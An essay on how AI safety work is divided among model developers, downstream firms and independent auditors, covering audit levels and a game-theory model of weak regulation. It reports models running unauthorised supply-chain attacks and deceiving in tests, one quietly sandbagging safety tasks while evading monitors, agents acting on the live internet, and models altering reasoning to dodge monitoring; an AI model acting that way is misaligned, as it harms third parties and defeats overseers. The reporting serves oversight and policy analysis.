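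| An emergency physician and a primary-care physician open the same chart | One of them does not get what that specialty needs | The fault is in the company's single prompt |
| A recent note corrects an allergy listed in an old one | The summary repeats the old entry | The result may depend on how the product dates and orders the notes |
| Two patients have similar names | The summary includes facts about the wrong patient | The record system retrieved the wrong notes |

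A good general test of summarisation might still catch the stenosis error. The other faults depend more heavily on the product or its readers.

The company could calculate an omission rate by dividing the number of missing facts by the number the clinicians required. If 200 charts each contained five required facts and the summaries missed 20 in total, the rate would be 2 percent. The company should separately count missing facts that could change a patient's treatment, since a low overall rate could hide them.

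Even if a random sample of *n* charts produces no dangerous summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*. After 300 charts without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or ten dangerous summaries a week in a hospital that produces 1,000 a week.

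Testing the whole product can also reveal a fault without revealing its cause. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier marks the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply on that basis. The exchange leads to a formal report over a moment of stress. A test of the product could catch this, but to explain it the firms would have to examine how the parts interact, and each firm usually sees only the parts it manages.

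### What downstream developers check

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied how people who build software on existing models handle safety in practice. They analysed interviews with 16 practitioners, surveyed 86 more, and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms.

In the survey, 97 percent of practitioners rated checking the content of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important, and 96 percent said the same of pretraining data. But only three of the 16 interviewees described examining what was in the datasets. Fourteen described testing a model's safety, but only five described reviewing information about the model, such as research papers or benchmark results. Eight relied on the model's supplier to follow good safety practice.

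Some of the tests were limited. One interviewee's team picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe, while others combined automated scoring with human review. In the survey, 16 percent of respondents gave testing a low priority for dealing with the model's behaviour, and 27 percent did so for dealing with misuse. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least frequent of the eight practices in the survey, and 12.8 percent of respondents never did it.

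Still, some downstream developers did work that would have been hard for the original developer. One interviewee's team was making speech-recognition software for children in several rural areas. It worked with local organisations to collect recordings in more accents, then used them to improve the model. Another interviewee rewrote test questions that assumed American culture so that they fitted a different one.

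In the incident database, about half the cases involved an unreliable model and 31 percent involved irresponsible or unintended use, including excessive trust in the output (a case could fall into several groups). Only 0.5 percent involved the content of pretraining data. Gao and colleagues point out that the database captures fewer data problems because it records what users experience. A user who receives a false answer can rarely tell whether it came from the training data, so the low figure is weak evidence that inherited faults are rare.

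The study does not show how well the downstream checks work. The practitioners described their own habits, and they may not have built any of the systems in the database. Only about one in eight interviewees and one in eleven survey respondents described a safety-critical system, so a company that sells software to hospitals may be more careful than most of the participants.

### Missing expertise and inherited faults

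The study supports the objection that many downstream firms lack the means to do this work. Among survey respondents, 83 percent agreed that a staff shortage was a problem, and 84 percent said the same of poor documentation. One interviewee at a small company mentioned a tight budget, and another at a large organisation said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough".

Gao and colleagues propose better documentation from developers, a practical safety checklist that policymakers and researchers keep up to date, and graded certificates for software that meets it. GovTech is building a shared testing platform so that each product team does not have to build its own. These tools would reduce the cost of testing, but a small clinical software company would still need clinicians to decide which facts a summary must include.

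Inherited faults are a harder problem. A company is unlikely to find a fault triggered only by an unusual phrase that someone planted in the training data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction* notes that a supplier can update a model outside the control of the company that uses it, so the company's test results may also go out of date. NTIA, which did not adopt the Center's proposal, wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses and deployers to report back on actual effects.

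Some faults arise only when many firms use the same algorithm, so no deployer can find them by testing its own product. The Center for Data Innovation describes research on employers that screen job applicants with the same algorithm; more than 700 companies use one vendor's screening tools. The research found that this can make hiring decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's previous method, because the employers no longer make independent judgements. An employer that tested its own product would see only the improvement in accuracy. The Center uses this research to warn against hasty rules on individual companies, but it is also a reason to have someone examine the combined effect across all of them.

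### Harm with no responsible deployer

Criminals who steal a model's weights or download an open-weight model will not test it for safety, and they can remove any filters around it. Perault proposes prosecuting them, as the law would for a crime committed with any other tool. Prosecution may deter ordinary fraud, but it comes too late to prevent a mass-casualty attack and may not reach someone in another country.

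Narayanan and Kapoor would protect the targets instead. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, similarly argues in the case of open models that society has to manage the consequences of misuse, because sophisticated users can already obtain models without effective restrictions. This is persuasive for phishing, where email filters work whether a person or a model wrote the message, but weaker where defences take longer to build than attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this in 2024, when they called for red teams to give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex cyberattack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before any downstream firm had the model and could have tested it to give such a warning.

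## The case for independent outsiders

People who want outsiders to do safety work make two separate claims. One is that outsiders should check developers' work, because a company is a poor judge of itself. The other is that outsiders can do useful safety research of their own. Checking depends mainly on independence and access. If the developer agrees, an outside assessor can test a model before any downstream firm has it. Research depends more on suitable models and enough computing power.

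### Conflict of interest

A developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to release, and it loses money when it delays a release. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Staff can also make mistakes without this pressure, because members of a close-knit team often keep their doubts to themselves. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the journalist Hashim accepts that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might be safe, but he thinks no developer of such models should get to decide whether they are.

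Anthropic promised to pause training, judged for itself whether the promise still made sense, and rolled it back in February 2026. There is a serious argument for such a change, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry about audits, that responsible companies will lose out if only the willing ones bear the cost. But a company that simply wants to keep selling could make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive weighed more in Anthropic's decision.

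An auditor could not have prevented this. Auditors can report that a company has broken its policy, but the company can rewrite the policy and pass an audit against the new version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and they concede that auditing needs meaningful standards. So the episode is at least as strong a case for rules that a company cannot rewrite as it is for auditors.

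### What an audit would cover

Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several of his co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test models, so they have a stake in demand for such testing.

Under the proposal, auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. They would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with weights and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal leaves out more diffuse effects, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

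Auditors would examine the whole company, including its models, software, computing hardware and decision-making, because findings about one model can be misleading about the company as a whole. Its public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker safeguards. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can make last month's result out of date, and components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Protecting the public service also does little to reduce the risk if a thief can copy the weights from the machines used for training. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach.

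The proposal covers developers but not firms that only deploy their models. Brundage and colleagues reason that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They leave risks in particular settings to separate assessments. A hospital could therefore buy a summariser built on a well-audited model and still not know whether its summaries leave out transplant assessments.

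### Four levels of assurance

The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The costs are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents | The auditor looked for a particular danger in this system and did not find it | The company's statements may be false, or the model may have abilities that take more skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
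| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its own release procedure | There may be problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs or skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
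| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it would cheat given the chance | The company may have a method of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a novel cyberattack. An AAL-1 auditor tries for three weeks to make the model do it and reports no evidence that it can. That report is weak evidence if the developer misled the auditor about the system. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the developer's own tests and confirms that customers are getting the version that was tested. An AAL-3 auditor would probably notice if the company were training a stronger model that it had not declared. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the worst, such as two governments that have agreed to limit AI development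 and don't trust each other's companies.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if there was investment in ways to protect company secrets. They thought investment might also make AAL-3 ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

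They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's *Featured Research* lists several later projects, including a review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and an attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The latter project goes beyond testing a model because it examines a safeguard inside the company.

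### Lessons from inspectors and accountants

Outside inspection has worked in other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of organisation that now inspects products from cars to medical devices. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it had a financial reason to look for faults that could lead to a payout.

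The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

Andersen was a separate company from Enron but was not independent of it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors are at risk when most of their income comes from a few large clients. AI has only a few leading developers, so any auditor that lives on their fees will be in that position. Accenture already has a similar tie to Anthropic. Its staff are to test safeguards inside the company, and it also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

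Weak outside checks also carry risks. Brundage and colleagues partly blame excessive self-certification for the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner involved in two fatal crashes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts about safety before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI auditor who checked only whether procedures were followed could also overlook such facts.

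The comparison with boilers is limited because a model may detect a test and behave differently. A boiler inspector knows what a dangerous crack looks like, and inspection doesn't change the crack. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about behaviour in other settings. Better access and stricter independence would not solve that problem by themselves.

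### An outside test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would also attack targets outside the exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing Astra did reached a real computer.

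OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive simulated software developers. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra often recognised the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning and went beyond them anyway. The attacks became much rarer but did not stop when AISI stated that everything not listed was off limits.

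An ordinary customer could not have run this test. AISI had the model before release and could read its reasoning. It also tested a version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. With the filters on, AISI would have learned less about what the model itself attempts. The test did not require access to the weights.

OpenAI had given a more favourable account in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3. It described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In AISI's test, however, Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

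Both results can be true, because ordinary coding tasks differ from security exercises. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, suggests that OpenAI trained away the failures it knew about and left the underlying problem in place. That would fit the results. AISI's test doesn't establish what OpenAI's training did, but it does give good reason to doubt that Astra's improvement extends to every setting. OpenAI amended the card on September 9 to warn that a lack of failures in its tests does not prove the model reliable elsewhere.

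AISI's figures don't estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use, where OpenAI's usual safeguards are meant to block such attacks. AISI thinks the main weakness of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It published its findings 25 days after Astra's release, too late for the first customers to consider them.

Outsiders can bring expertise that a developer may lack. For a later test, AISI built a simulated company network with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were present, and a configuration error gave the models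 a better starting position than AISI intended. The test is therefore better evidence of the difference between the models than of the danger to a well-defended company.

Outside testers also miss things. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered in November that Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. The two findings concern different models and don't conflict, but OpenAI found the problem in its own internal work, which outsiders do not normally see.

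Testing can itself be dangerous. In one security challenge that AISI ran 122 times, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An outside assessor that handles dangerous models needs strong security of its own, which makes independent assessment more expensive.

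### Research without a developer's help

Outsiders can do a good deal of safety research on open-weight models, and repeat one another's experiments, without asking anyone's permission. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested worked mostly on such models. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which biologists use, removed dangerous abilities without much damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning might restore the dangerous abilities, however.

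Some developers publish more than the weights. Ai2, a US non-profit research institute, also releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. A researcher can then search the training data for the source of a false medical claim, or compare checkpoints to find when an unwanted behaviour appeared.

Researchers can also train small models from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did, which gives them all the access a developer would have. But they cannot easily find out whether the result holds for a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. By comparison, the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs with partners, totalled £27 million when it announced its first 60 projects.

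Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, at least in hacking. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Safety findings can become outdated within a few months. OpenAI tested how well its models could alter their written reasoning when instructed to, an ability that makes them harder to monitor. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express. GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026 and Astra in September. Someone who studied only a model like GPT-5.5 might reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor.

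Some questions also require access to the developer's training process. An outsider can study reward hacking in a small open model, but would need Anthropic's records to find out why Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer.

### Staff and money

A common objection is that outside assessors are too few to do this work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. The product engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work in 2026 outnumber METR's staff by more than three to one.

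Money is becoming less of an obstacle. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer would hire its own.

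METR's new commitments would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, far more than there are leading developers. Finding qualified people is harder, especially since many of them work or used to work for the companies that need auditing. Still, auditors don't need as many staff as the company they audit, because they can check samples of its work and automate some tests, as AISI did with its simulations. The shortage matters more at AAL-3, where auditors would have to monitor every model continuously for years. It matters most for research that requires training a leading model, which even METR's enlarged budget couldn't cover.

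Governments could supply some of the missing capacity, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most can hire enough experts or keep up with the industry. They therefore want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. AISI's tests show that a government body can find problems in the newest models, but testing a model is a narrower job than auditing a company.

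## The case for shared duties, and how a rule on one firm changes another's effort

Developers, downstream firms and outside assessors can each do some safety work that the others can't. A fourth position therefore makes each party responsible for the work it has the information and control to do.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of the largest models. Under this guidance, an organisation should take responsibility for a safety task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. Two organisations can therefore be responsible for the same task. The opportunity to develop a capability also counts, so having no clinicians on staff would not excuse a clinical-notes company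 from checking summaries.

### Where each party has control

Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) applies a similar principle to open-weight models. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites, and firmly supports open weights. He would make developers responsible for testing a model and for the decision to release it. Sites that host models would have to show where a file came from and that nobody has altered it. Product builders would be responsible for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

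His example is a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run code. The model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on things the model's developer doesn't control: the tools and permissions that the agent's builder provided, and the access that the computer and the database allow.

Buytaert compares this with road safety. The government sets standards for cars and tests drivers before it licenses them. Bars can lose their licences, and in many US states a bar may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision.

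The same reasoning can put a heavy duty on the developer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or keep its safeguards in place, so the release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

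*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, recommends identifying a harm precisely and then finding the actor best positioned to prevent it. For a narrow harm, this may give the same answer as Buytaert's principle. If a product drops old notes without warning, the company that wrote the software is best positioned to fix it and controls the relevant choice. The two approaches give different answers when several firms could each prevent part of a harm and a regulator has to decide whether to regulate one of them or all.

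### A game between a developer and a specialist

Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, thinks it is a mistake to look for the one actor best placed to do safety work, because a rule on one firm changes what the others do. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their large suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants have to inspect the food anyway.

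Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this worry as a mathematical game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on July 20, 2026, and Yildirim (2026) reported on it the next day under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is broader than the result, which concerns weak rules that fall mainly on downstream firms.

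The game has a developer and a *specialist*, a downstream firm that adapts the developer's model for one field. Both know the rules before they start. The developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀·b₀². The specialist then raises safety to b₁, at a cost of c₁·(b₁ − b₀)². Since costs rise with the square of the effort, the first improvements are cheap and later ones are increasingly expensive. The finished product earns revenue of r·b₁, so a safer product earns more. The developer gets a share δ (delta) of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest:

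developer's profit = δ·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, called a *safety floor*, for either firm or both. Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each extra unit of safety brings the specialist 0.5 in revenue. It adds safety until any more would cost more than it brings in, which happens 0.25 above the developer's level. The developer knows the specialist will add 0.25 whatever level it starts from. It faces the same costs and gets the same share, so it also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

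### How a weak rule backfires

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can now invest nothing, leaving the specialist to supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist's costs almost quadruple, from 0.0625 to 0.2401, but it stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves its entire cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises to 0.245. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

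Without the floor, the developer would gain nothing from this. The specialist would add its usual 0.25, and the developer would earn only 0.125 from the less safe product. The rule changes the developer's behaviour because it guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference.

In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. With a floor just above 0.375, final safety falls by about a quarter. With a lower floor, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its effort, so it keeps its effort unchanged. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety below its original level, as long as both firms stay in the market. Laufer calls a floor "weak" if it is at or below the level that the firms would have reached without it. A rule that only writes the industry's current practice into law could therefore count as weak.

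### Floors on both firms

If the regulator sets floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, each firm contributes 0.5 and final safety is 1. Each earns 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.25. The product is twice as safe as with no rule, and both firms earn more.

The two firms could not have reached this result with an informal promise. If the developer invested 0.5 as promised, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25. The specialist would then earn 0.3125 and the developer 0.125, which is less than the developer would earn with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it does not invest 0.5. Each firm pays the full cost of its own effort but gets only half the revenue that effort brings in, so both do too little. Laufer and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each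 has a reason not to. The pair of floors lets each firm rely on the other's contribution.

The table gives the results for these rules and for two others, all from the same formulas.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
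| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone makes the product as safe as the pair of floors does. The developer has to contribute 0.293, since with any less the specialist would make a loss and leave, but the developer takes all the profit. So in this simple version of the game, the main reason to regulate the developer too is that the specialist would otherwise do most of the work for no profit. In a real market, a firm with no profit could not survive an unexpected cost, and the product might disappear.

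A floor on the developer alone also improves safety, but only up to a point. In this example, the developer would leave the market if it had to contribute more than about 0.68, so final safety could not exceed about 0.93.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the benefit to both firms may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. A less flattering explanation is that they want protection from competition, which Buytaert warns the largest laboratories could gain from rules only they can satisfy. A game with only one developer can't separate these two motives.

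### The general result

Laufer and colleagues prove that the result in the example above holds in every game of this form, whatever the costs, as long as both firms get some of the revenue. In each such game, some floor on the specialist, set somewhat below the safety level the firms would reach without it, makes the product less safe.

To see why, suppose the floor is just below that level. If the developer cuts its effort and the specialist does just enough to meet the floor, the product is almost as safe as before, so the developer loses very little revenue. It saves much more than it loses, because the specialist was making a profit and will take on a good deal of extra work before it leaves. As the regulator moves the floor closer to the old level, the developer's loss shrinks towards zero but its saving does not.

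A second theorem shows that if the regulator sets floors for both firms slightly above what each would do on its own, safety and both firms' profits rise. At the level a firm would choose voluntarily, a little more effort costs it about as much as it brings in, so the required increase alone barely reduces its profit. The firm also gets a share of the revenue from the other firm's extra effort.

The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer keeps more of the revenue. If the developer kept only a fifth in the example, the range would shrink from 0.375–0.5 to 0.45–0.5. The prediction that the developer stops investing altogether depends on a fixed split, but safety still falls slightly if the firms can renegotiate their shares after the regulator announces the floor. In the paper's calculation with a floor of 0.49, firms that maximise their joint profit give the developer almost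 88 percent of the revenue. The developer then invests 0.245, nearly as much as with no rule, but final safety is still 0.49.

In a fuller version of the game, the firms can invest in performance as well as safety, and spending on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. In a June 2025 revision of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak floor on the specialist can still backfire whenever both firms would have invested in both qualities without a rule, whereas a floor on the developer alone does not backfire.

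Setting floors for both firms can also backfire if the developer's floor is too low. In the original example, a floor of 0.1 on the developer and 0.49 on the specialist still leaves final safety at 0.49, because the developer cuts its contribution to 0.1. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the developer's floor at about 0.24, almost the 0.25 it contributes voluntarily.

### How far the game resembles the real market

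Laufer says that the model does not measure any existing law, and that policymakers cannot use it to choose between audits, taxes, liability or something else. The theorems show what profit-seeking firms would do under certain assumptions, some of which fit AI poorly.

The least realistic assumption is that safety is a single quantity and the specialist can supply whatever the developer leaves out. Only the developer can do some safety work, such as filtering dangerous material from the pretraining data. Suppose 0.2 of the required 0.49 had to come from the developer, and the regulator could check for it. Without the developer's part, the specialist could not comply and would leave the market, so the developer would supply exactly 0.2. The developer would earn 0.205, still more than with no rule, and final safety would again be 0.49.

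If the regulator could not check whether the developer had done its part, the specialist could do enough other safety work to pass the test while the product still lacked a protection that nobody downstream could add. The clinical-notes company, for example, might measure omissions carefully and still have no way to detect misinformation planted in the training data. The case for a direct duty on the developer is therefore strongest where tests of the finished product cannot reveal what the developer failed to do.

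Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist in their game never makes a model less safe. They acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can weaken safety, and they leave that case for later work.

The example also assumes perfect enforcement. No inspector can directly measure whether a clinical summariser has a safety level of 0.49, and some firms will ignore a rule if they expect to get away with it. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the specialist will obey the floor of 0.49. The developer's most profitable choice is then to contribute 0.05. If the specialist obeys, final safety is 0.49. If the specialist ignores the rule, it adds its usual 0.25 and final safety is only 0.30. Poor enforcement could therefore make the damage much greater than in the original example, because the developer has cut back expecting the specialist to do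 work that it doesn't do.

Enforcing a floor on the developer may be just as hard. Outsiders often can't tell how a developer filtered its data or whether it repaired a weakness, which is one reason to involve independent assessors. If the developer evaded its floor of 0.5 while the regulator still held the specialist to 1, the specialist would again do most of the work for no profit.

The assumption that buyers pay for safety is realistic for some faults. A hospital has a reason to pay more for a summariser that misses fewer facts, if it can measure the difference. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, because the victims would probably be other people. If nobody pays for safety and the firms would otherwise invest nothing in it, a floor can't reduce safety, which is already at zero. The theorem therefore applies more to ordinary product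 faults than to catastrophic misuse, unless something else, such as fear of lawsuits, makes preventing misuse profitable.

Finally, a weak rule in one field could do most of its harm in another. The main proofs involve one developer and one specialist, but a real developer sells the same model to many firms. Suppose it sells on identical terms to a medical software company and a legal one, each with the same costs and revenue as the specialist above. With no rule, the developer would contribute 0.5, because its effort now earns revenue from two products, and both products would reach 0.75. If a regulator then set a floor of 0.74 for the medical company only, the developer would do best to cut its contribution to 0.25. The medical product would reach 0.74, but the legal product, which the rule does not cover, would fall to 0.5.

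Laufer and colleagues leave competition among specialists and among developers to future research. Competition could change the result in either direction. A developer that cut its safety work might lose customers to a rival, or every developer might cut back because all their customers faced the same rule.

This gives a regulator considering a rule for downstream firms good reason to ask what safety work the developer already does voluntarily and whether it would keep doing it, though it doesn't give the regulator a number to use. Perault and the Center for Data Innovation want regulation to focus on how people use AI, but neither proposal, as presented, would stop a developer from leaving more of the work to its customers.

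### Whether anyone is accountable

The main objection to shared duties is that they let each party blame another. Suppose a patient gets the wrong treatment because a summary listed a severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate. The hospital blames the software, the software company blames the base model, and the model's developer says it never approved it for clinical use. Each may be partly right, and, as Wang and colleagues argue, nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. Even Buytaert concedes that open weights make responsibility harder to assign, because different organisations may train, host, fine-tune and deploy the same model.

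Responsibility can also become unclear before anything goes wrong. Half of the practitioners Gao and colleagues interviewed trusted the model's supplier to follow good safety practice. In the break-ins Anthropic reported in July 2026, the models reached real systems even though both Anthropic and its outside evaluator were in a position to take precautions.

If duties depend on control, a firm might also try to escape them by giving up control. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor how people use them, and a software company that never reads its error logs doesn't know about the errors. Buytaert argues that the developer controls the decision to release the weights and is responsible for it. Barrett and colleagues count a firm's opportunity to develop a capability when assigning duties, so the software company would still have to read its logs.

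Supporters of shared duties can also reply that sharing need not mean one vague duty for everyone. In Buytaert's road-safety example, a court can decide that a bar should not have served a drunk customer without first settling whether the customer's brakes were faulty. Regulators could write similarly specific duties for the clinical summariser:

- The developer tells its customers before it changes the model, and reports the weaknesses that its own tests found.
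- The software company measures omissions on real charts before it launches the product and after every change to the model.
- The hospital gives physicians time to check summaries against the notes and sends their complaints to the software company.

An inspector could check each of these before any patient came to harm. The hospital's failure to pass on complaints would not excuse the software company's failure to test.

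Specific duties can still leave gaps. In the workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh imagine, a database, a classifier and a language model together turn a moment of stress into a formal report. Even if each component works as its maker promised, a list of separate duties for each maker might leave nobody responsible for the fault. Barrett and colleagues recommend that organisations share information about identified risks with downstream developers, regulators and users. This helps with known risks, but someone also has to look for faults that appear only when the parts work together. The firm that assembles the product is the natural choice because it decides which parts to combine, though it may need the other firms' help to find a fault's cause.

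Product liability, as Wang and colleagues describe it, deals with the gaps by making every firm in the chain of sale liable to the injured person, so the patient does not have to prove which firm's part caused the error. The firms also have a reason to agree in advance who will test what, because any of them may have to pay for a fault that nobody looked for.

But such agreements may be unfair. A small software company that depends on one developer's model has little power to refuse a contract that makes it pay for the developer's mistakes. The developer could then cut its own safety work and leave the cost to the smaller firm, as it does in the game. To prevent this, a regulator would have to give the developer some duties that it cannot transfer by contract.

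## What auditors can find without weights or training data

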